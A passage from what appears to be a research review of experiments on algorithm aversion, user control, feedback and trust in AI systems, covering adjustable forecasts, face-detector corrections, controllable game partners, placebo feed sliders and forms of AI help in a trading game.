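A fourth group saw all of the model's forecasts without making this choice, and could use them as much as they liked. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see its forecasts. This is a weight of advice of roughly 0.56, which means they moved more than half of the way towards the model's forecasts.

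People who chose the model and could make only limited changes stayed closer to it, differing from its forecasts by about 5 percentiles on average. But that average leaves out everyone who rejected the model. If those people's own forecasts differed from the model's by a typical 18.7 percentiles, the whole group that could adjust by 10 would have averaged about 8.1, almost the same as the group with complete freedom. In this study, showing everybody the forecast seems to have worked as well as asking people to commit to it.

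The second study, with 816 online workers, tested how much control people needed. Among those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2.

Letting people move a forecast by up to two percentiles raised use of the model by 21 percentage points, although the option had almost no practical value. Even perfect adjustments would have cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, and both errors earned the same 20-cent bonus. Allowing larger adjustments may still matter a little, since with about 200 people per group, the true difference in use between a 10-percentile limit and a 2-percentile limit could be as large as 12 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test a limit below 2 percentiles, so their results don't show whether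 people would also use the model more if their adjustments had no effect.

People also made smaller changes, on average, than they were allowed to. The average change was 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5 and 1.3 when it was 2. If people had a fixed idea of how wrong the model was, those with the tightest limit should have hit it almost every time. They seem to have based their judgment of how large a correction was reasonable partly on the limit, so the designer of a control has some influence over how people use it.

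### Whether this is aversion to algorithms

A follow-up experiment with 2,014 people compared the model with another participant's forecasts. The researchers described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. So the appeal of control isn't specific to algorithms. People also chose the algorithm about twice as often as an equally accurate human, which is hard to reconcile with a dislike of algorithms as such. They mostly seem to resist giving up their own judgment.

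*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct advice from an algorithm as aversion, and reports rates of 45.1% for the general public and 44.4% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The paper notes that this measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The study found no aversion.

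The figures without control may also be low because some people chose their own forecasts to avoid doing work for nothing. In the first two studies, people who chose the unchangeable model still had to make all 20 forecasts themselves, although these no longer affected their pay. Being able to adjust the model gave people a reason to make the forecasts.

### After people had seen the model err

In the first two studies, people chose whether to use the model before they had any experience with it. Aversion is usually strongest after that experience, so the third study, with 818 online workers, had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

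People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, whether or not those changes were limited. At least at first, they were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way, even though it had just been far off. Most wanted to combine it with their own judgment. But participants who had been able to make changes were more likely to rely on the model entirely (30%, compared with 12% of those who hadn't), and they rated its accuracy higher relative to their own.

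This may be a lasting effect of control, but differences in feedback could also explain it. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own ability. They could blame the model for the errors and imagine doing better. People who had adjusted the forecasts had seen how badly they did. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have contributed. To separate the two explanations, the people who used the model unchanged would have had to make practice forecasts and see how wrong they were.

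An anecdote suggests the effect may last. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, two of the researchers describe working with schools that received a model's recommendations and could change as many as they liked. The schools were sceptical at first, but over time they came to use the model almost as it was.

### The effect in other tasks

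Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task. Their 280 participants used the weather and the time to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and the model was off by about 80. When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes.

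Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found much the same with German students who forecast share prices.

| Experiment | Changes allowed | Chose the model without control | Chose the model with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | 10 percentiles, or any 10 forecasts | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | 2 to 10 percentiles | 47% | 68–71% |
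| Dietvorst and colleagues, follow-up | 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 44% | 69% |

The increase was between 21 and 25 percentage points in every study except the first, where it was larger mainly because so few people chose the unchangeable model. When people could adjust the model, roughly 70 to 75% chose it in every experiment, so a quarter or more still chose their own forecasts.

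The rise from 47% to 70% is an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations, which is large compared with other attempts to reduce aversion. *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found an average effect of 0.23 across all kinds of intervention. Changes to the setting in which people interact with the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55, though that category may include more than user control.

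Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model would lead more people to use it. Their model added up a separate curve for each of six factors, such as temperature and time of day, and about half of the participants saw plots of these curves. Among participants asked to choose, 63.9% of those who had seen the plots picked the model, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

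The study was too small to show that explanations don't matter, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 11-point drop to an 18-point rise. The test of explanations was also fairly weak, because participants saw the plots before they knew they would have to choose, and the plots described the model in general, not why it made a particular prediction. Still, for deciding what to build first, the evidence for an adjustment button is much stronger than the evidence for explanatory plots.

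### Control over how the model is built

Few-shot preference training gives users process control, and the evidence that this kind of control increases reliance is thinner and more mixed.

In a third version of the share-price experiment, students who chose the algorithm could pick one of four settings for how strongly it took market sentiment into account, but they couldn't change its forecasts afterwards. Gubaydullina and colleagues found that 58% of this group chose the algorithm, compared with 44% of those with no control and 69% of those who could adjust the output. They conclude that control over the output reduces aversion more than control over the input.

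About 52 people per group is too few to support that ranking. A simple test on the numbers of people gives p ≈ 0.14 for the difference between input control and no control, and p ≈ 0.25 for the difference between input and output control. Input control might have no effect, or it might work as well as output control. The researchers also kept input control's influence on the forecasts small so that students couldn't spoil a good algorithm.

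*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compared two forms of process control. Letting people choose the model's training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change which factors the model used did not. Combining process control with the ability to adjust the output did not reduce aversion more than either one alone.

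That last result fits with the test-score experiments, where how much people could adjust the forecasts made little difference. Perhaps most people want some control and don't much care what form it takes, while a minority won't give up their own forecasts whatever the designer offers. If so, when users can already cancel an agent's bookings, letting them also teach it their preferences may not persuade many more people to use it, although it could still improve the bookings.

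It is less obvious why choosing the training algorithm works when changing the inputs doesn't. Ordinary users are unlikely to know which algorithm will forecast better, so the benefit probably doesn't come from believing they have improved the model in some specific way. Changing the inputs may make people think about what the model leaves out. These are guesses, but the difference in results matters here because giving an agent examples is more like changing its inputs, which didn't work, than choosing its training algorithm.

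The results also depend on who takes part. Cheng and Chouldechova, who recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, only partly confirmed the earlier findings on adjustable output. In an earlier version of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they discuss how hard it is to replicate such studies with crowdworkers. One difficulty is that some participants don't pay attention. In their third study, Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 206 people who failed a reading check, about one for every four they kept. The effect of adjustable output has now appeared in several tasks and populations, but there is much less evidence comparing kinds of process control.

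Professional forecasters may react differently from crowdworkers. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that earlier research found letting forecasters select a model and set its parameters can make them more satisfied and less inclined to change the results afterwards. Forecasters are often good at avoiding the worst model, even if they don't always pick the best. Process control might therefore reduce interference with a model even if it didn't bring in new users.

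All of these experiments gave people control before the system had made a mistake they were asked to fix. Correcting a system's mistakes one by one is different and can lower trust.

### When more use isn't better

In the test-score task, using the model more was nearly always a good idea. In the second round of the third study, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. An intervention that gets people to switch from their own forecasts to the model's will improve the results, even if it works by flattering them.

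How much damage people's changes can do before they cancel this benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose control raises use of the model from 47% to 70%, as in the second study. If the changes did no harm, the average error across everybody would fall from

0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

to

0.70 × 18.2 + 0.30 × 24.5 ≈ 20.1

The benefit disappears if people's changes add about 2.1 percentiles to the model's average error. In the second round, people who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, slightly less than the model alone. People who could change them freely were off by 20.3, 2.1 more than the model. By this rough estimate, limited control helped and unlimited control only broke even. The comparison is imperfect because people chose their own method for that round, but those who had a limited option also did better overall than those who had an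 unlimited one.

The bike-rental experiment doesn't show the same advantage for limits. Average errors were 128 bikes with no control, 110 with limited changes and 100 with complete freedom, and the last two weren't significantly different. But everyone in the free group saw the model's predictions, while about a quarter of the limited group had rejected the model and predicted on their own.

Of the 165 people who could see and change the model's bike predictions, 67 beat the model, compared with one of the 68 who worked alone. The group's error of 100 was still well above the model's usual error of about 80, so the others must have added more error than these 67 removed.

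Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured more directly how much people's changes reduced accuracy. They gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the same test-score task and had them choose between forecasts from the model and forecasts from another person. The researchers selected forecasts from the two sources that differed by at most 2 percentiles. One group had to accept the forecasts they received, and the other could change them as much as they liked.

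When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, they chose the algorithm over a person 66% of the time. Letting them change the forecasts raised this by 7 points. The effect is much smaller than in the other experiments, but this experiment tested something different. People could adjust the forecasts from either source, and nobody could choose to work alone, so the result shows only that control made the algorithm more attractive relative to a person.

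The final forecasts were less accurate when people could change them, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. The difference was statistically significant but small, well below the 2.1 percentiles that would cancel out the benefit of higher uptake. Participants who could make changes were still more confident in their answers, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

More worryingly, people adjusted forecasts less often, and by less, when the model or the other person had made a big mistake. They changed 64% of the ordinary forecasts but only 60% of those that were off by 26 percentiles or more. When they did change a forecast, they moved the ordinary ones by 11.3 percentiles and the very wrong ones by 9.6. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake".

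That may be a little harsh on the participants, who saw the same nine facts as the model. A forecast is very wrong mainly when a student did far better or worse than those facts suggest, and nothing on the screen would reveal which students these were. The experiment shows that a human check adds nothing when the human knows no more than the model, which is a good reason not to rely on one in such cases, but not that people would miss an error they had the information to spot.

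Being able to overrule a system makes people readier to adopt it, but users of real systems can still hardly ever do so. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users can confirm or modify each assessment, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. Yet its positive predictive value is only 18%, which means that about four in five of the people it flags don't go on to reoffend. These two figures don't prove over-reliance, because high agreement could be reasonable if most of the assessments are low-risk and correct.

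None of these experiments on user control used a model that was clearly worse than the participants. If the model's average error had been 30 percentiles instead of 18, the same 23-point rise in use would have made the group's forecasts worse by about 1.3 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people might refuse a much less accurate algorithm even if they could adjust it. That seems likely when people know the error rate in advance, as these participants did, but a traveller trying a new booking agent usually doesn't know it.

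On the other hand, the traveller has information that the participants didn't have. Dietvorst and colleagues point to earlier research in which forecasters with important information that the algorithm lacked could improve its forecasts by making large changes. A traveller who has to be at a wedding on Saturday morning is in that position, so a limit on how far they could change the agent's booking would hinder them.

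## Giving feedback to a system can lower trust in it

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people trusted a system less when they gave it feedback to correct its mistakes, even when the system improved in response. The researchers had expected feedback to increase trust, at least when the system improved. The result is also surprising because people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts.

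### Correcting a face detector

The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. An AI system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. Eighteen of the photos had mistakes, either a face with no box or a box around something else.

Everyone judged whether the boxes in each photo were right. The feedback group also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group in the instructions that the system would learn from their corrections after each round, and a 45-second pause made this claim more believable. They told the other group only that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

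The corrections had no effect on the system's accuracy. For a third of participants, accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 80% and then 90%. For another third it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%.

Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements, including "The system performs reliably", and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score.

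The feedback group trusted the system less than the other group did, by about 0.45 standard deviations (η² = 0.049). A randomly chosen person who gave feedback would report lower trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63% of the time. The feedback group also thought the system was less accurate, though this effect was slightly smaller (η² = 0.035).

People noticed whether the system was getting better or worse. Yet trust didn't differ significantly between the three accuracy patterns, and Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that improvement cancelled the effect of giving feedback. The study could easily have missed such a cancellation, because each of the six combinations had only about 25 people. If feedback had not lowered trust when the system improved, and had lowered it by twice the average amount when the system got worse, the study would have had only about an even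 chance of detecting the difference.

The experiment also didn't measure reliance, since participants never had to decide whether to use the system for anything.

### Three follow-up experiments

Unlike the other group, the feedback group corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from them. In July 2026, the team released three more experiments, the first of which varied these two factors separately. It used the same photo task, with accuracy fixed at 80%, and had 107 participants. It reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups.

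Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who repaired boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, with a p-value just under 0.05. Repairing boxes had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy just missed statistical significance.

The team still concludes that giving feedback lowers trust and perceived accuracy when there is an objectively correct answer. The 2020 experiment supports this. The new one doesn't confirm it, but an experiment of this size would miss an effect as large as the original about a third of the time, so it doesn't refute the conclusion either.

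The other two experiments used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. It was right 80% of the time. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the system's choice of subject and rated the highlighted words, and a third also chose better words. The two feedback groups believed the system was learning from them.

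| Experiment | Task | People | Effect of feedback on trust | Estimated accuracy over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Faces | 153 | Lower trust | Depended on the accuracy pattern |
| Follow-up, first | Faces | 107 | Not significant | Fell |
| Follow-up, second | Textbooks | 144 | Not significant | Rose |
| Follow-up, third | Textbooks | 94 | Not significant | Rose |

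The team's explanation is that feedback does no harm when it expresses an opinion. People can reasonably disagree about which words best show that a passage is about history, but whether a photo contains a face is a matter of fact.

However, the subject of the passage is also a matter of fact. The second group corrected plain errors about it, much as people had corrected the face detector, and showed no significant loss of trust. Unlike the face detection task, the textbook task also gave reasons for the system's answers, and correcting the subject took much less work than redrawing a box. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly. None of the three new experiments found a significant effect on trust, so the claimed contrast depends on comparing the textbook results with the 2020 experiment.

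### Distrust and mistrust

In the follow-up experiments, people's estimates of accuracy changed even though the true accuracy stayed at 80%. Their estimates fell between the first and third rounds of the face task and rose in the textbook task. The team calls the fall "distrust" (too little trust) and the rise "mistrust" (misplaced trust). These words are nearly synonyms in everyday English, so "over-trust" would be a clearer name for the rise.

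All three experiments measured trust only once, at the end, so the claim that it changed over time rests on the accuracy estimates. A rising estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who first guesses 65% and later 78% has moved closer to the true accuracy.

The order of the passages may also explain part of the rise. In the second experiment, everyone saw the passages in the same order, so the later ones may have made the system look better. The third experiment varied the order, and the effect of round was much smaller (η² = 0.045, down from 0.166), although its participants were also students instead of online workers. There was no sign in the experiments that these trends depended on whether people gave feedback, so the trends probably have more to do with the two tasks than with the effects of training a system.

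### Why correcting errors might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Suppose a person takes 3 seconds to confirm that the system got a photo right and 15 seconds to fix an error. If the system gets 24 photos right and 6 wrong, the person spends 72 seconds on its successes and 90 seconds on its errors, so more than half of their time goes to a fifth of the photos.

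The first follow-up experiment gives this idea some support, since repairing boxes affected people's impressions and believing the system was learning did not. But the experiment can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of annoyance. Redrawing boxes is tedious, and people may have rated the system lower because they had to do it.

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice of training examples can affect how much people trust a system. Its 605 participants believed they were training a system to recognise a dog breed. Some saw only images on which the system had low confidence, and others saw only images on which it had high confidence. Everyone then reviewed the system's labels on 25 new images of both kinds. The low-confidence group reported less trust and changed 22% of the labels, compared with 11% for the high-confidence group.

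These participants all gave feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what giving feedback does by itself. The low-confidence group had also seen more mistakes, which is a good reason for doubt, and their doubt may have been more appropriate than the other group's confidence. The system's confidence averaged around 78% across the images, and its labels were right about as often as that confidence implied. So roughly a fifth of the labels in the final test were wrong, and the high-confidence group must have left at least about half of those errors uncorrected.

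Outside an experiment, users concentrate on errors without being told to. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people spend more time on feedback and give more detail when a robot makes mistakes.

Another possible explanation is that people who think they are teaching a system expect it to improve quickly and lose trust when it doesn't. If so, the loss of trust should be greater among people who believe the system is learning, and smaller when accuracy rises. Neither pattern appeared, which counts against this explanation, but both tests were too small to rule it out.

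The last explanation is that people don't see clear errors when they give feedback on a matter of opinion. The textbook experiments can't test this, because one passage in five had a plainly wrong label. A better test would keep the system's output the same and change only the question. For example, one group could correct a system that picks out photos containing a face, while another tells it which of the same photos make good portraits.

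### When giving feedback raises trust

Giving feedback doesn't always lower trust, even when the task has right and wrong answers. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey and messages about baseball. Participants reviewed a model's labels on 20 emails. Some could correct the labels, some could tell the model which words to look for, and some could give no feedback. As an explanation, half of each group also saw the three words that had influenced the model most.

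The researchers ran this experiment twice, with 180 people each time. The first model was right on about 76% of test emails. People who gave it either kind of feedback trusted it more and were less frustrated than people who couldn't give feedback. The effect on trust was about as large as the one Honeycutt and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction.

Explanations lowered trust in this weak model, apparently because they exposed its poor reasoning. Among people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, 73% expected to be frustrated if they used the model, compared with about a quarter of those who gave feedback without seeing explanations.

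The second model was correct about 94% of the time, and feedback no longer had a clear benefit. People who had to tell the model which words mattered without seeing which words it was using trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations. They may have wondered why a model that was nearly always correct needed so much help, or they may not have known what would improve it.

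One result from the weak model may help explain why the two teams' findings differ. People who told the model which words to look for rated it as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, yet they trusted it more. They may have rated the accuracy of the model they had just seen, but based their trust on the model they expected to get. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would learn from their feedback after all 20 emails, and asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's messages. In the face experiment, people had already seen two supposed updates and were rating a system that was still making mistakes.

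So the chance to give feedback may raise trust while people still expect the system to improve, and lower it once they have seen the results. Neither team tested this. Expecting improvement was realistic for the weak model. When the researchers applied each person's feedback afterwards, its average accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. The strong model gained at most 1.4 points.

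Many people also expected the model to learn without their help. Of those who gave the weak model no feedback, 53% thought it would now get an email right that it had previously got wrong, compared with 82% of those who gave feedback. One participant said that such programs "get better as they function". A system that keeps making the same mistakes may therefore disappoint even users who never tried to teach it.

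Trust may hold up better when people can see a system learning. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) had people either teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning to behave in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to making almost none. Teachers' trust held up better than supervisors' after the early mistakes, and teachers ended up trusting the robot more with other tasks, even when it learned slowly. They also took more credit for its progress.

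That improvement was larger than the rise from 70% to 90% in the face experiment, and teaching a robot manners is probably more engaging than redrawing boxes. Performance can also get worse during teaching. When 60 people taught a real robot to recognise objects over five sessions, their trust fell if the robot forgot objects it had already learned.

### Preference pairs and corrections

In few-shot preference training, users usually express their tastes. When a traveller chooses between a €410 ticket with a layover and a €560 nonstop, neither ticket is the agent's mistake. There is therefore little reason to expect this kind of feedback to lower trust the way redrawing boxes did. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments used preference pairs.

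Feedback may be more likely to lower trust when the agent learns from edits or cancelled bookings. If the agent has already bought a ticket with an eleven-hour layover, the traveller has to cancel it and find another flight. This will feel a lot like fixing an error, even though whether to accept a layover is a matter of taste. When people give feedback and how much work it takes may affect their trust more than whether they are expressing a preference or correcting an error.

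Developers also use preference pairs for tasks with right answers, such as mathematics or coding. A user comparing two solutions to the same equation may find that one or both are wrong. Such pairs could draw attention to the model's failures, especially if the software selects problems on which the model is unsure. The model often learns most from these problems, and Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend choosing preference pairs on much the same basis. Developers could ask for the user's choice without showing which answer the model favoured, so that the user isn't constantly marking the model wrong.

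Losing some trust can be the right response, though. If an agent keeps booking flights for the wrong day, a few examples of the traveller's preferred layovers won't fix the error, and the traveller should check the dates before paying.

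## Visible, hidden and fake controls over an AI system

People may prefer a system they can adjust because they like having control, or just because they like how it behaves once adjusted. Seeing the system's settings could also help, even if they can't change them. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tried to separate these effects with a cooking game that people played alongside an AI.

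### A kitchen partner with adjustable habits

The game is a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs, one controlled by a person and the other by the AI, share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players one point, so they have no reason to compete.

The AI learned by reinforcement learning: it practised the game many times and came to favour actions that earned rewards. At the start of each practice game, the software drew a random weight for each of three actions: adding an onion, plating a soup and delivering it. Each time the AI took one of these actions, that action's weight was added to its reward, so a negative weight acted as a penalty. The AI also received the weights as input, so it learned to play differently for different weights. Anyone can then change how it plays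 by changing the weights, with no further training. McDonald and Gonzalez call this method Behavior Shaping.

Participants had two controls, one for onions and one for plating and delivering, and could set each to Encourage (+1), Neutral (0) or Discourage (−1). In training, an AI with its plating and delivery weights both at +1 earned 3 points (1 + 1 + 1) for plating and delivering a soup, but only 1 if its partner did so. With both weights at −1, it lost a point if it served the soup (1 − 1 − 1 = −1) and still earned 1 if its partner served it, so it learned to leave that job to its partner.

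People chose the settings before a round and couldn't change them until the round ended. This is closer to process control than to outcome control, although the AI didn't learn from the people it played with.

In a first experiment, 59 people compared this AI, with all its weights at zero, to one trained in the standard way. In four of the five kitchens, teams delivered more soups with the new AI and most people preferred it. People evidently like a partner that helps them score, so the main experiment had to account for scores.

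### Control or a better fit

In that experiment, 116 online workers played with three versions of the AI in each of two kitchens. With the Controllable partner, they chose the settings and could see them throughout the round. The Fixed partner had random settings that the workers could see but not change. The Hidden partner also had random settings, but the workers couldn't see them. After each round, they rated their partner on a 21-point scale.

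| Rating | Fixed compared with Hidden | Controllable compared with Hidden | Controllable compared with Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 | +0.33 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 | +1.16 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 | +1.21 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Seeing the settings made the partner seem more predictable but not clearly more effective or enjoyable. Choosing them added little predictability but raised the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings. These comparisons hold the team's score constant. In the same analysis, each extra soup raised the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings by about 1.2 points, which is about as much as control did.

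Comparing Controllable with Fixed comes closest to isolating the effect of control, because people could see the settings in both. The comparison still isn't clean, because the Fixed settings were random and players chose the Controllable ones themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for the settings and the kitchen, which removes the average effect of each setting but not the effect of how well it suited a particular player. Someone who likes delivering soup will enjoy a partner that sticks to the onions, whoever chose that setting. A system can fit a user this well without offering any control. A better test would give people the settings they had chosen earlier but tell them the computer had picked those settings.

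The comparison between Fixed and Hidden is cleaner because both partners had random settings. It is good evidence that showing people a system's settings makes it seem more predictable, even when they can't change them.

For the last round in each kitchen, participants picked which partner to play with. After adjusting for scores and settings, the analysis predicted that most would pick the Controllable one in every kitchen. Participants earned a bonus for each soup, so this choice, unlike a rating, could affect their pay. The result doesn't prove that they valued control for its own sake, because after three rounds with the Controllable partner, a player might have found settings that worked and expected to earn more by reusing them.

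Because the analysis holds scores constant, it doesn't show whether control made teams better at the game. In three of the kitchens, people tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although other combinations scored at least as well on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people accept a lower score in return for a more predictable partner. But people had only three rounds to try nine combinations before the final round, so they may not have known which was best. In the kitchen where the AI had to do all the cooking and serving, the vast majority encouraged both.

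### When the partner ignores its settings

Participants also rated how well the Fixed and Controllable partners followed their settings. Each point lower on this scale went with an effectiveness rating 0.55 points lower for the Fixed partner and 0.73 points lower for the Controllable one. The results for enjoyment were similar. For partners with an average score on the scale, control raised the effectiveness rating by 0.94 points. By these figures, that advantage would disappear for partners scoring about five points below average.

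So a control that works badly may be no better than no control. This conclusion is based on how well players thought the partner followed its settings, because nobody varied how well it actually did. A player who was annoyed with the partner for another reason may have rated it lower on both scales.

### Sliders that do nothing

A player can see when a partner that is supposed to add onions walks past them, but it is much harder to tell whether a setting in a news feed has worked. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used this difficulty in an interview study and an online study. They gave a Twitter feed a slider that supposedly controlled how popular the posts were. One version worked, while another showed posts at random.

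Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. A fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider. When the feed didn't match their expectations, viewers often blamed themselves, even if the slider was fake. In the game, by contrast, people gave their partner lower ratings when they thought it had ignored its settings.

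A team that included Vaccaro later tested this again with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake one, no slider, or a button that swapped the first two threads. Some of those without a slider saw the feed in random order. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and the random feed. The effect of the fake slider was therefore probably even smaller.

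Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. The researchers estimated that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and that this slightly raised satisfaction. People who didn't touch the slider were no more satisfied than people without one. This fits the idea that users get what they expect, but participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways.

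Low use doesn't fully explain the weaker result. In a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, more than 60% of those with the working slider used it, yet that group was on average about as satisfied as people with no slider. People who had a slider tended to feel more in control even if they didn't use it, but that feeling didn't make the non-users enjoy the feed more.

Hsu and colleagues suggest a better explanation for the difference. The original study showed people ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let them see new posts even when it was fake. In the later study, people could keep scrolling to see more. The fake slider in the original study may therefore have been useful, even though it didn't do what it was labeled as doing.

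Other evidence suggests that the illusion is weaker than people once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people and finds that choosing between equally good options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely makes people feel more likely to win. In *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020), letting users appeal decisions to remove content didn't make the system seem fairer or more trustworthy.

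The feed experiments measured whether people liked what they saw. Participants weren't asked to choose between feeds or follow a recommendation, so the results can't show whether a fake control would make people rely on a system more. They do show why developers should be careful with satisfaction ratings. Users of a booking agent with a slider that doesn't work could blame themselves for layovers they didn't want and still rate the agent slightly higher than one without a slider.

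### A slider that didn't make students feel in control

Conversely, a control that works may not make people report more control. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) tested a slider on a Belgian website that recommends maths exercises. They analysed results from 71 students aged 12 to 17 in three groups. One group had no slider, the second could use it to ask for easier or harder exercises, and the third also saw a chart of how the slider changed their estimated level.

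The website gave students and exercises ratings like those of chess players. The chance that a student with rating L would solve an exercise with rating E was

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − L)/400))

The system looked for exercises that a student had about a 70% chance of solving. For a student rated 1,500, that meant exercises rated about 1,353. The slider could raise the student's rating by up to 10%, to 1,650, and the system would then recommend exercises rated about 1,503. If the student's real ability was still 1,500, the chance of solving one fell from 70% to about 50%. The slider therefore made a real difference, although it could affect only the last four of the six exercises, which students did in three pairs.

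Students with the slider didn't report feeling more in control than students without it. Ooge and colleagues doubt that their questions measured this properly. The answers were polarised, perhaps because the questions were so broad that students understood them differently. The scores were also almost unrelated to any other measure, and students' comments and behaviour showed that they knew about the slider and often used it. Students with the slider scored somewhat higher on questions about changing their preferences, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for those who had the slider without the chart.

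The slider also had no detectable effect on trust. The average difference was 0.00 on a single question about trust, answered on a seven-point scale, and a statistically insignificant 0.15 on a broader measure. With only 22 and 25 students in these two groups, the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations, so the slider may still have had a modest effect.

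Students who saw the chart as well as the slider had higher trust than students who had only the slider, by 0.78 points on the single question and 0.40 points on the broader measure. Ooge and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant increase. With the usual two-sided tests, the first difference would still be significant but the second would not.

It is also unclear whether the chart worked by showing students the effect of their control. Most students' estimated levels rose, so most charts showed improvement, and Ooge and colleagues think this may be why the website seemed more benevolent. No group saw a progress chart without a slider, and such a chart might have raised trust just as much.

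The students who commented on the slider liked it a lot, but they didn't trust the website more or express a clearly stronger intention to return. They also had to do the exercises the website recommended, so the experiment doesn't show whether a slider would make students more likely to follow recommendations by choice.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured what people prefer, what they use and how often they follow advice in the same experiment. Its 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. The researchers scored each group by the value its trades created, as a share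 of the maximum possible.

Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model:

- The **adviser** suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The **coach** waited for the player to draft a move and then commented on it.
- The **delegate** made the move for the player, who couldn't change or cancel it.

Players could use the help on any turn or play by themselves. The other players couldn't see whether they had used it.

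| Form of help | Offers made with its help | Preferred for future games | Change in group score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 55% | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 43% | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 49% | 19% | +0.084 |

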